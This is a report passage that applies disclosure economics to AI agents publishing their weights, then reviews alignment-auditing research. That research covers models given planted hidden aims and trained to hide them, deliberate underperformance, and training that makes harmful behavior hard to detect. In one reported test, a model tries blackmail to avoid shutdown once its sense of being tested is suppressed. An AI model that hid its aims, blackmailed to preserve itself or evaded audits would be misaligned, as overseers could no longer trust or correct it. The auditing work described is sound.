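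Mahmud and colleagues also measured how far below average receivers estimated the facts that senders left out. With 12 facts, the gap was a small 0.03 to 0.10 on the study's weighted scale. With 24 facts, it was −0.01 for Kimi, 0.00 for Gemini and −0.02 for GPT-4.1-mini, so these three treated a missing fact as about average. That resembles naively reading nothing into an omission. But senders in MixTalk can leave facts out innocently, and the measure compares estimates with the overall average rather than with the true values of the omitted facts, so it can't show whether the models were too trusting.

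The experimenters varied what the receiver could verify in one pairing, a Grok sender and a GPT-5-mini receiver. When the receiver could check nothing, the sender lied far more and the receiver's accuracy fell. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped lying but left out unfavorable facts. The receiver's accuracy was highest in that version.

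The Grok receiver was already able to do the task but used its checking budget badly, and advice about where to look helped. Mahmud and colleagues told it which kinds of claim the most successful receivers had checked, and limited it to slightly more checks than those receivers had used on average. With 24 facts, its checking costs fell by about 19% and its payoff rose by 6.5%, with no loss of accuracy. With 12 facts, its payoff rose by only 0.8%.

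Every check in MixTalk returns an answer the receiver can understand, but no tool does this for an agent's intentions. A counterparty with a weight file and unlimited checks would still have to know what to check for and what the results meant.

### Disclosures that only some customers understand

Grossman excluded information that is hard to communicate, such as the ulcer specialist's papers. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers* (Fishman and Hagerty, 2003) includes it. In the paper's model, a seller knows its product's quality and can disclose it, but only some customers know enough to understand the disclosure. This report calls these customers readers and the rest non-readers. If the fraction of readers, r, is too low, the seller may not disclose.

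An example with the same assumptions shows how this can happen, using numbers that do not come from the article. A single seller has a product that is equally likely to be of high or low quality. The product costs nothing to make and is worth 100 to a customer if its quality is high and 40 if it is low. The seller knows the quality and can give every customer a truthful technical report. Readers learn the quality from the report, while non-readers see that they have received a report but can't tell whether it shows high or low quality. The seller then charges everyone the same price.

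If neither type of seller hands out a report, customers expect a value of 70, so both types charge 70 and everybody buys. Suppose that 20% of customers are readers and a high-quality seller considers disclosing. The readers would pay 100, but the non-readers, who learn nothing from the report, would still pay only 70. The seller therefore gains nothing by disclosing. If it raises its price to 100, only the readers buy, and it earns an average of 20 per customer. If it leaves the price at 70, it earns 70 per customer, the same as before.

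The unraveling argument fails at its first step here because most customers won't pay the best type of seller more for disclosing, and the seller has to set its price with them in mind. Setting a price just for customers who read the disclosure would benefit the seller only if they made up more than 70% of all customers.

In earlier theories, there was no reason to require disclosure by law, because either the seller disclosed voluntarily or nobody wanted disclosure to be mandatory. Fishman and Hagerty find that when some customers can't understand the disclosure, a mandate helps informed customers, doesn't affect uninformed ones and harms the seller. The example gives the same result. If both types of seller must hand out reports, the high-quality seller still charges 70 and sells to everyone. The low-quality seller also charges 70. The readers refuse to buy from it, but it sells to the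 other 80% and earns 56 per customer, averaged over all customers, which is more than the 40 it would earn by cutting its price enough to sell to everyone.

| | Nobody discloses | Both types must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality seller, revenue per customer | 70 | 70 |
| Low-quality seller, revenue per customer | 70 | 56 |
| Reader, average gain | 0 | 15 |
| Non-reader, average gain | 0 | 0 |

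With the mandate, readers gain 30 when the quality is high and avoid a loss of 30 when it is low. Without it, they would have bought both times and broken even. Non-readers still buy both times, gaining 30 or losing 30, so they break even on average. The mandate is neutral for them only in this average sense, and a non-reader who buys the low-quality product could fairly complain that the report did not help her.

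Fishman and Hagerty conclude that mandatory disclosure should be most common where product information is relatively difficult to understand. They are predicting who would want such laws, which does not imply that the laws help people who find the information difficult. A rule that forced AI agents to publish their weights would help the counterparties that can analyze them. It would do little for the others unless the behavior of those who can analyze weights changed what agents offered to everyone.

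### What a non-reader can infer from the fact of disclosure

A non-reader in this market still sees that the seller has disclosed something. She might reason that only a seller with a good product would release a report that experts can read. Whether she is right depends on how many experts there are.

Suppose that non-readers believed this and would pay 100 to any seller who gave them a report. A low-quality seller could then hand out its own unflattering report and charge 100. The readers would walk away and the non-readers would buy. With 20% readers, it would earn 80 per customer, twice what it would earn by admitting low quality, so it would disclose and the non-readers' belief would be wrong. Their belief is correct only if imitation doesn't pay, which requires

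100 × (1 − r) ≤ 40

or an r of at least 0.6. Above that level, the readers protect everybody else. A non-reader can pay 100 for a product worth 100 without understanding a word of the report, because a low-quality seller can't afford to lose the customers who do understand it.

Between 60% and 70%, two market outcomes are possible. If non-readers trust reports, high-quality sellers provide them and the trust is justified. If non-readers ignore reports, no seller provides them.

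In another case, a non-reader can learn from silence but not from disclosure. If r is 20% and customers are certain that a seller without a report is low-quality, a silent seller earns only 40. Both types therefore hand out reports, and the results are the same as under the mandate. Grossman's patient is in a similar position when she compares doctors' lists of papers.

A counterparty that can't read weights could reason in the same way that an agent with bad intentions would never publish its weights, for fear of what somebody would find. This reasoning is sound only if enough of the parties the agent wants to deal with can detect bad intentions in weights, or would hear from someone who can. If hardly anyone can detect them, an agent with bad intentions can publish its weights as safely as any other agent.

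Publishing weights exposes an agent's weaknesses, but accepting that exposure is a sign of good intentions only if it does more harm to agents with bad intentions, or if agents with good intentions gain more by publishing. A counterparty might be impressed by the risk even when neither condition holds. For example, a phrase that tricks an agent into revealing the highest price it will pay harms an honest agent as much as a dishonest one. And if nobody can read intentions from weights, an honest agent gains no more by publishing than a dishonest one does.

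All of this assumes that the receiver knows what the sender could have disclosed. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness*, by Francetich and Schipper (2025), describes an earlier result by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper that unraveling breaks down when a receiver may be unaware of some aspect on which the sender has evidence. Such a receiver can't infer anything from the absence of that evidence. A counterparty that has never considered that an agent might have secret instructions will not wonder why it hasn't seen them, even if it could understand them and reads the disclosure closely.

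A sender can remove this unawareness, and its decision to do so may be informative. Francetich and Schipper study a buyer who hires a contractor without knowing the full range of possible costs. If she has overlooked only higher costs, every contractor with such costs has a reason to mention them, because her offer would otherwise not be worth accepting. If she has overlooked only lower costs, no contractor mentions them, because doing so would make every contractor look worse, and she has no way to notice them herself.

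### Information that a receiver can use

So far a receiver has been either a reader or a non-reader, but understanding comes in degrees. Xu, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure of how much a message helps a receiver with limited abilities. Let X be the message and Y the fact that the receiver wants to know. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the receiver is able to carry out, where each rule f takes a message and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. The definition has two parts:

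H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average value of −log f[X](Y) that any rule f in V achieves

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

−log f[X](Y) is a penalty for giving the truth a low probability. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is 0 if the rule gave the truth a probability of 1, and 1 bit if it gave a probability of one half. The penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. H_V(Y | X) is thus the uncertainty that remains when the receiver uses the message as well as it can. ∅ stands for having no message. Usable information, I_V, is the amount by which the message reduces the receiver's uncertainty.

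Suppose an agent is equally likely to be well or badly disposed, and it publishes an encrypted document that states which. Somebody with unlimited computing power could try every key until one produced readable text, so in the ordinary sense the file contains the full 1 bit of information about the agent's disposition. A receiver with the key can use all of it. A receiver with an ordinary computer and no key can do no better than assign each disposition a probability of one half, as it would have done without the file. Its uncertainty stays at 1 bit, so the file gives it 0 bits of usable information.

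A receiver may also understand the weights only in part. If its best method identifies the agent's disposition correctly 80% of the time, and it assigns 80% probability to the method's result, its remaining uncertainty is about 0.72 bits, so the usable information is 0.28 bits.

The measure describes the best a receiver could do, which may differ from what it actually does. Suppose the partial reader is as accurate as before but claims to be 99% sure each time. Its average penalty is about 1.34 bits, more than the 1 bit it would have received by ignoring the file. The message contained usable information, but reading it left the receiver worse off because it was overconfident in its reading.

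Usable information can also grow without anyone adding a fact. In standard information theory, processing a message can preserve or lose its information about Y, but cannot add any. Decrypting a file for a receiver who lacks the key preserves that information but raises the receiver's usable information from 0 to 1 bit. More attention would not have had this effect, since the receiver could have studied the encrypted file indefinitely and still put the probability at one half.

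A weight file is less opaque than an encrypted file, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and watch what it does. How much a receiver can learn from the file also depends on what it wants to know. A receiver might be able to find the agent's weaknesses but learn little or nothing about the agent's intentions.

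## Senders who make disclosures hard to read

A sender can often make a disclosure needlessly hard to read. A lawyer who must hand over a damaging memo can send it with fifty boxes of irrelevant paper. A lender can explain a penalty in four pages of legal language when one plain sentence would do. Neither sender lies or withholds anything, and a reader with unlimited time and skill would learn the truth. Most readers have limited time and skill, so a truthful disclosure can hide a fact almost as well as not disclosing it.

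In theory, only the worst sender should make its disclosure hard to read. Suppose the five types from the earlier example must all report their numbers, but each can choose between a plain report and one so convoluted that the receiver can't understand it. A convoluted report then works like silence, so the unraveling argument applies again, and only type 1 has no reason to write plainly. The argument requires only that the receiver notice that a report is convoluted and draw the right conclusion about who would send it.

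This prediction is hard to check outside a laboratory because many disclosures are complex for good reasons. General Electric's 2014 annual report, for example, was 257 pages long, and a reader can't easily tell how many of those pages were necessary.

### An experiment with sums

In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) avoided this problem with a game in which a report was complex only if the sender made it so. They recruited 294 subjects at Harvard Business School, who each played 30 rounds, as sender or receiver at random each time. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and had to report it, but could choose the report's length. At length 1, the receiver saw the number itself, and at length 20, the receiver saw 20 integers between −10 and 10, picked by a computer, that added up to it. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the number without a calculator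 or scratch paper, and if time ran out, the computer guessed at random.

As in the same team's experiment on silence, receivers earned more for closer guesses and senders earned more for higher ones. After every round, both players saw the secret number, the length of the report, the guess and their own payoff.

Senders used 15 or more integers in 38% of their reports, mostly when the number they were reporting was low, although they should have reported every number above 1 plainly.

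| Secret number | Reports with 15 or more integers (%) | Reports with 5 or fewer integers (%) | Average guess minus secret number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.8 | 14.5 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 72.1 | 11.5 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 61.6 | 19.0 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 48.6 | 27.5 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 39.0 | 34.4 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 25.4 | 45.5 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 19.8 | 58.3 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 14.1 | 71.0 | −0.28 |
| 9 | 12.8 | 72.9 | −0.37 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 79.6 | −0.40 |

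The last column covers reports of every length. Part of its pattern would appear even if receivers reasoned perfectly, because a wrong guess about a 1 can only be too high and a wrong guess about a 10 can only be too low. Comparing the average guess with the average true number for long reports is a better test. For reports of 15 or more integers, the true numbers averaged 3.71 and the guesses averaged 4.22. Without the computer's random guesses, the averages are 3.72 and 4.10, so receivers still guessed too high on average.

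Senders with low numbers therefore gained by obscuring them. With the lowest possible payoff counted as zero, senders with a 2 could expect 71% more than if every sender had reported plainly, while receivers could expect about 31% less. Some senders still reported 1s and 2s plainly. When these same people received a plain report, they tended to guess one higher than the true number, so Jin and colleagues suspect that they valued candor and were rewarding it in others.

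Feedback did not solve the problem. In the silence experiment, receivers who saw the truth after every round eventually guessed almost correctly. In this one, receivers' average error on long reports, in either direction, fell only from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten. Some of those errors came from adding incorrectly, which learning the secret number afterwards would not prevent. In separate sessions, 66 subjects played without feedback, and the average error on long reports was 1.16, compared with 1.13 in the main sessions. Senders became better at choosing when to be obscure. Their reports of a 1 grew from an average of 14.5 integers to 16.0, and their reports of a 10 shrank from 5.8 to 2.5.

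### Overconfidence in one's own reading

Most receivers seem to have guessed too high even though they knew that long reports usually came from senders with low numbers. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked subjects for the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 integers. They classified 12.6% of subjects as naive because their answers were too high, but most subjects' answers were too low. The average answer was 2.5 and the true average was 3.6, while the average guess after such reports during the game had been 4.2. Subjects earned nothing for accurate answers, though, and may have been thinking mainly of the last few rounds.

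Overconfidence could explain this. To measure it, the experimenters gave 160 of the subjects a test with four sums of 20 integers each, then asked how many they had answered correctly. About a third (33.8%) overestimated their score. With only four questions, some people will do so by bad luck. The group as a whole was not far off, since 72.5% thought they had at least three sums right and 63.8% did.

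Even modest overconfidence matters when the sum points to an unlikely number. Suppose a receiver adds up a long report and gets 7. Only about 5% of the long reports in the experiment came from senders with a 7. In the test, about 72.5% of the sums that subjects finished in time were correct. If wrong sums are spread evenly over the other nine numbers, the chance that the secret number really is 7 is

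(0.05 × 0.725) / (0.05 × 0.725 + 0.95 × 0.275/9) ≈ 0.56

A receiver who believes that 95% of her sums are correct would put the chance at 0.90 instead. Her estimate of the number would average about 6.7, when it should average about 5.5. She can make this mistake even if she knows exactly how rarely senders obscure a 7, because she trusts her arithmetic too much to change her mind.

Jin and colleagues tested both explanations with a model of how receivers guess. The receiver in the model adds up the integers, makes errors as often as subjects did on the test, combines the sum with the true distribution of numbers behind long reports, and chooses the best guess. It also guesses at random 7.4% of the time, a rate they estimated from short reports. They then made 12.6% of receivers naive, made receivers as overconfident as the test results implied, or did both. The table compares the model's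 results with the actual guesses, leaving out rounds that timed out.

| Average guess minus secret number, long reports | Numbers 1–3 | Numbers 4–7 | Numbers 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual guesses | 0.77 | 0.10 | −0.89 |
| Model without biases | 0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| With naivety | 0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
| With overconfidence | 0.75 | 0.02 | −0.90 |
| With both | 0.76 | 0.03 | −0.89 |

Accounting for overconfidence brings the predictions close to what receivers did, while accounting for naivety barely improves them. Accounting for both fits no better overall than accounting for overconfidence alone. Naivety has more of a role in individual subjects' answers, where both naive and overconfident subjects guessed higher than others. A subject's guess was about 0.24 higher for each extra sum she wrongly believed she had solved.

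The model probably overstates the role of overconfidence, though, because it treats all receivers as one average person. Someone very good at addition is right to trust her sums, but in this model her behavior looks like overconfidence. Jin and colleagues suggest a longer test that would measure each person's errors separately.

Telling receivers how often senders obscure each number may not help much either. The experimenters gave 70 subjects a second set of sums and told them how common each answer was, matching how often each number was behind a long report in their own session. The subjects overestimated the 1s by 0.95 and the 2s by 0.82, compared with 1.33 and 1.27 in the game. With so few subjects, the improvement could be due to chance.

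Adding 20 small integers is far easier than reading a neural network, and the subjects were people, so the experiment applies to AI agents and their counterparties only by analogy. The problem could be worse with weights, because people tend to overrate their performance more on harder tasks, according to a review by Moore and Healy that Jin and colleagues cite. But a counterparty with no method for reading weights has no result to be overconfident about. The counterparty most at risk has a method that works some of the time. If its software finds no sign of deceit in a weight file, that result is like the receiver's sum of 7, and the counterparty may forget how often the software is wrong.

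### Obscurity that works on rational receivers

Senders can benefit from obscurity even when receivers make no mistakes such as naivety or overconfidence. Jin and colleagues briefly describe an experiment by De Clippel and Rozen (2020) that studied such a case. An obscure message in that experiment was a display of red and blue balls, which the receiver had to count to find out which color was more common. Most senders chose to be obscure, as rational senders in that game would.

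Their theory assumes that the sender's choice takes effect only some of the time, so a message can come out obscure when the sender wanted it clear, and that reading an obscure message takes effort. Together, these assumptions create enough uncertainty to stop unraveling completely.

The five-type example shows why accidents matter. Suppose a quarter of all reports come out unreadable whatever the sender wants, and receivers know this. If only type 1 chose to be unreadable, the average type behind an unreadable report would be 2.25, because some reports from types 2 to 5 are unreadable by accident. Type 2 would then gain by choosing to be unreadable too. That would lower the average to about 2.2, which is still better than 2 for type 2 but worse than 3 for type 3. The two worst types therefore make their reports unreadable, and receivers cannot tell these reports from the accidents even though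 they reason correctly.

Hard-to-read disclosures can also wear receivers out. In *A Search Cost Model of Obfuscation* (2012), Ellison and Wolitzky consider shops that sell the same good to rational customers, who must spend time at each shop to learn its price. If each further hour of searching is more tiresome than the last, a shop that wastes a customer's time makes her less willing to visit the next one. She can therefore end up paying more even if she misjudges nothing.

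A receiver usually learns something from a sender's choice to be obscure, but not if the sender made that choice before knowing its own type. *Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025) models a firm that decides how costly it will be to research its product before it knows whether a buyer will like it. Suppose the buyer gains 100 if she likes the product and loses 50 if she doesn't. Without further information, she buys if the chance that she will like it is more than a third. If the chance is 40%, the firm does best by making research impossibly expensive, and she buys every time.

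If the chance is only 30%, she will not buy without learning something. If she could learn everything without effort, she would buy 30% of the time. The model's formulas imply that the firm could raise this to about 37% by making research moderately difficult, because she would then accept some risk of a bad purchase to save effort. Linhares and Monte note that a law requiring disclosure would not make research easy, since the firm could add as much pointless information as it liked.

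### True statements that are vague

*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) introduces its experiment on vague disclosure with the example of a tenth-ranked college that calls itself a top-ten college. The claim is easy to understand, but it leaves out the exact rank, which would disappoint the reader. In the experiment, each sender had a number from 0 to 5. Under flexible rules, senders could name any range that contained their number. Under precise rules, they had to report the exact number or say nothing.

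Under flexible rules, a sender with a 2 does best by saying "2 to 5". A sophisticated receiver works out that a sender with a 3 would have said "3 to 5", and guesses 2, while a naive receiver takes the middle of the range and guesses 3.5. Every sender except the worst therefore discloses something. Precise rules reduce the number of senders who disclose, because those with low numbers stay silent, which is now their only way to mislead naive receivers.

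The rule can still be worth having. In the model, if half the receivers are naive, senders with a 0 or a 1 stay silent under precise rules. A naive receiver's average squared error then falls from 2.29 to 1.42, because only those senders can still fool her. A sophisticated receiver's error rises from 0 to 0.08, because she can no longer tell a 0 from a 1.

In the experiment, senders disclosed more under flexible rules, and naive receivers made smaller mistakes under precise ones, as the model predicts. The overall gain in accuracy from precise rules was not statistically significant, because a few senders under those rules had a 5 and did not report it. The gain was significant among self-interested senders, and Deversi and colleagues argue that firms are more like them. Receivers also became less naive over the 15 rounds, each of which ended with information about payoffs. Receivers may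 therefore learn to see through vagueness more easily than complexity, perhaps because they need no further skill once they have understood the trick.

A weight file gives every number exactly, so a rule requiring precision would not make it more readable. Such a rule could change what developers say about their agents, though. Without it, a developer whose agent was honest in 52% of its tests could truthfully report that it was honest in most of them.

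### Complexity aimed at certifiers

A receiver that cannot read a disclosure may rely on a certifier, such as a rating agency or an auditor. The sender can then make the disclosure hard for the certifier to read. Perez-Richet and Prady (2012), in *Complicating to Persuade?*, model a sender who has a good or a bad product and wants a certifier to approve it. Each product has a natural level of complexity, and departing from it takes the sender effort. For example, an academic paper needs certain concepts to express its idea, and it takes work to remove them or add extra ones. The certifier sees how complex the description is, decides how well to understand it, and then approves or rejects the product. Each further gain in understanding takes more effort when the description is more complex.

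Bad senders copy the complexity of good ones, because they would give themselves away otherwise. The certifier can't tell them apart by complexity alone, but complexity still affects how strict the certifier is. Suppose 80% of products are good, and the certifier considers a wrong approval as harmful as a wrong rejection. If it understood nothing, it would approve everything. A more complex description moves it toward approving, which helps bad senders and also protects good ones from mistaken rejection. If only 30% of products were good, the certifier would reject by default, and both kinds of sender would simplify their descriptions.

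In this model, senders add complexity only if the certifier approves by default, and even then not always. Good senders also want the certifier to understand their products, which can outweigh their reason to add complexity. Perez-Richet and Prady show that, under this default, senders still add complexity if even a diligent certifier can reach only a limited understanding. An auditor of AI weights may well be in that position, so the main safeguard would be its default. Approving agents unless the auditor finds a problem gives developers a reason to make problems hard to find, whereas rejecting agents unless it finds convincing evidence that they are safe gives developers a reason to help it look.

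More funding for certifiers may not make disclosures easier to read. *The Benefit of the Doubt*, a study of patent applications, shows that applicants obscure their ideas more when examiners are lenient, and that giving examiners more resources can increase obscurity. The same may be true of auditors, who also have to decide what to do when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Complexity that carries real detail

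A sender with very good news can also issue a complex disclosure. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, point out that a company with a promising technology may need technical language to show how promising it is. In their model, a manager can issue a simple statement that every investor understands, a more informative complex statement that only sophisticated investors understand, or a complex statement full of irrelevant detail. Sophisticated investors recognize the irrelevant detail as padding, but other investors can tell only that the statement is complex.

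In the model, managers with very good news choose a detailed statement, those with very bad news choose a padded one, and those in between choose a simple one. Some managers have no choice about how they disclose, since otherwise the usual unraveling would occur. In one equilibrium, which always exists, share prices rise on average after a complex statement and fall after a simple one, so a receiver who treated all complexity as bad news would be wrong on average.

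Company reports show the same pattern. Aghamolla and Smith sorted American companies' quarterly results from 1994 to 2019 into ten groups by share price reaction. They found the most complex writing in the groups with the best and worst reactions. The differences are small, about 0.1 points on an index that averages about 19.6, but they are larger among companies with many institutional investors, who are presumably better readers.

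A receiver who cannot analyze weights cannot tell a detailed disclosure from a padded one. If she avoids both, she loses the best partners along with the worst, but she also discourages padding. In the market experiments in *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets* (Fehr and Wu, 2025), sellers struggled to sustain product features that only added complexity, because buyers tended to avoid complex products. A receiver who avoided hard-to-read AI agents would give up more than those buyers did, because a neural network's size makes it harder to read but also contributes to what it can do.

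### Natural and chosen difficulty in weights

Training sets weights to improve the network's performance. The weights are hard to read even if nobody intends it, and whether the agent is well or badly disposed. In the sums experiment, by contrast, senders chose to make their reports long, and 78% of the reports with 15 or more integers came from senders with a 5 or lower. A receiver who knew only the length of such a report had good reason to be suspicious.

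Suppose instead that 99% of badly disposed agents and 95% of well-disposed agents have weights that the counterparty cannot read. If the counterparty initially thinks the two kinds are equally common, it should raise its estimate that an agent is badly disposed from 50% to only 51% when it finds the weights unreadable. The five-type example gives a similar result. If nine in ten reports are unreadable by accident, the average type behind an unreadable report is 2.94, just below the overall average of 3. Difficulty in reading the weights is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that an agent or its developer is concealing anything.

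Difficulty is better evidence about the sender when a disclosure is harder to read than it had to be, and a receiver can only judge this if it knows how hard the disclosure had to be. For weights, it could compare the file with those of other agents of similar size and design. Suppose most developers publish weights in a common format, with the settings needed to run the model and a label for each component, but one developer publishes a file with meaningless labels, no settings, and extra layers whose effects cancel out. Its agent would behave the same without these changes, so they make the file harder to read for no technical benefit.

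The counterparty could also ask for a clearer version. A developer can restore labels or supply missing settings in an afternoon, so refusing to do so is suspicious. Even an honest developer cannot explain in plain words what each of several billion numbers contributes to the agent's behavior, so refusing to do that reveals almost nothing. The counterparty might not know which requests are easy to meet, but it could hire an engineer who does, even if the engineer can't read the agent's intentions either.

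A developer chooses a network's size and general design before training, when it doesn't yet know how the agent will turn out. As in the model by Linhares and Monte, these choices reveal little about the particular agent, even if the developer made them partly to keep outsiders from understanding its products. Changes made after testing the agent reveal more, because by then the developer may have found something it wants to hide.

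Deliberate obfuscation is harder to recognize when it happens during training. A developer could train a network in a way that scatters the traces of some behavior across many components, and the finished weights file might look like any other. A counterparty would need training records, or a version of the agent from before that training, to tell whether the weights were deliberately made hard to analyze.

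Even when a counterparty can show that a developer deliberately made an agent's weights harder to read, it should not conclude that the agent has bad intentions. The developer may have been trying to keep attackers from finding the agent's weaknesses.

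## What a counterparty can learn about intentions from published weights

To learn an agent's intentions from its weights, a counterparty has to run the model on inputs of its choice, examine the network's internal state as it runs, or train the model further. It can't read the intentions directly from the file, even when the developer has done nothing to obscure the weights. Researchers have tried all three methods to find out what a language model is disposed to do, mostly on models in which they or their colleagues had planted hidden aims, so that they could check the answer.

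### Three uses of weights

The simplest use of the weights is to run the model. A counterparty can often question an agent through the developer's online service, but the developer can filter the questions or rule out some ways of asking them. With the weights, the counterparty can ask anything in private, as often as it likes. It can write the opening words of the agent's answer and let the model continue, have the model write the user's next message, or drop the chat format and have the model continue a plain text. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses all three methods, because a model that has learned to hide something as an assistant may reveal it in another role.

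The counterparty can also run experiments to find out what causes a model's behavior. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated investigator that looks for odd behavior in a model's answers, edits the prompt, and samples 30 new answers to see whether the behavior goes away. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function's output in 26 of 30 answers. After the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

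An investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments costs about $1 to $2 when a Claude Opus model runs it, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. A counterparty could use the same method to test whether an agent still keeps a promise when nothing in the prompt suggests that anyone will check, but would learn only about the situations it thinks to try.

Examining the network's internal state requires more expertise. As a network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers, called activations, that people cannot interpret without tools. Some of these tools require little compute. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs one matrix for each layer, and each reading then takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

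Other methods take much more computation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Using this method requires training both copies for each model and generating a new description for every activation, which takes too much computation to do for each word of a long transcript.

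In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the computation needed by describing the average of many activations. This made it easier to detect a fabrication that ran through a whole passage, but harder to detect a secret word that appeared mainly at the start of an answer.

A counterparty can also train the model further. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change their own behavior. The models became substantially better at this, even on prompts from a source not included in the training. Training them to explain their behavior in their own words gave mixed results. This use needs the most preparation, because the counterparty has to collect many finished investigations as training data and employ someone who can run the training. It also changes the weights, so the counterparty learns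 about an altered copy of the agent it will deal with.

### Audits that look for a planted objective

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden aim, and other people who have not been told the aim try to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) used a model disposed to exploit biases it attributed to reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was toward recipes with chocolate, which the model would add even to banana bread. The model was also disposed to hide its aim from users. Some teams could only question the model, while others could also look inside it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the aim.

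Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, but automated investigators can. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave the same model to an AI agent equipped with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent found the model's objective in only 13% of its attempts, partly because it fixated on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

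AuditBench extends the game to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior using either sample conversations demonstrating it or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a mild method or a stronger one that also penalized confessions.

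An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments). It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the hidden behavior. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool. The table gives some of the results across all 56 models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5 |
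| Text completion with a helper | Questioning | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages with a helper | Questioning | 53.2 |
| Supplying the start of the answer with a helper | Questioning | 51.6 |
| Transcripts of ready-made tests | Questioning | 30.9 |
| Steering toward honesty | Changing activations | 22.3 |

The helper is another model that writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Without the helper, the same three ways of questioning did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator used them badly, and it never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

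Internal tools helped only with some of the easier models. Among models with only mild training against confessing, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with an internal tool for those that had learned their behavior from documents, but stayed at about 34% for those that had learned it from demonstrations. With the stronger training against confessing, internal tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. The tools sometimes distracted the investigator. For example, steering a model toward honesty produced confessions to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

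The best tool also depended on the behavior. Some models were skeptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. For one of them, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with an internal tool that breaks activations into recognizable features, and 15 with either text completion or supplied openings. Other models gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool exposed this favoritism, but having the model write the user's messages exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, because the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. A counterparty would want to know about such behavior, since an agent could treat only a few partners unfairly.

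The results suggest that running the model with varied and unusual prompts is currently a better use of the weights than examining its internals. They don't show that weights are useless, because anyone who holds the weights can use every tool in this comparison. Questioning the model can also fail. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and others in which questioning was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

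A counterparty mainly needs to know how much a clean audit should reassure it. Suppose one agent in ten has bad intentions, and an audit never accuses an honest agent. If the audit catches 58% of the bad ones, a clean result lowers the chance that the agent is bad from 10% to 4.5%. The average success rate was 22.2% on AuditBench's hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing. At that rate, a clean result lowers the chance only to 8%.

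Both figures make the audit look more useful than it would be to a counterparty. The investigator succeeded if any one of its ten guesses was correct, but a counterparty with ten suspicions would not know which to believe. Every model in AuditBench also had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

### What internal tools have read out

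Audits of planted behavior give success rates but say little about large models in commercial use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied the J-lens to several of Anthropic's. The lens estimates which words an activation disposes the model to produce, now or later:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

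Here h_ℓ(t) is the activation after layer ℓ at position t in a text, and h_final(t′) is the activation after the last layer at the same or a later position. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second. Averaging it over a thousand texts gives the matrix J_ℓ. W is the network's table for turning a final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. "Norm" rescales the result, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities, which the reader sees as a ranked list of words.

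In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the list included "leverage" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. The list also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model recognized the test. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the patterns for words like "fake" from its activations, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. The share of runs in which it wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%.

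This gives weights an advantage over questioning. A firm that tests an agent in mock negotiations can use the weights to try to suppress the agent's recognition that the negotiations aren't real, and see whether its behavior changes. The result can also count in the agent's favor. In most of the altered runs, Claude still refused to blackmail on ethical grounds.

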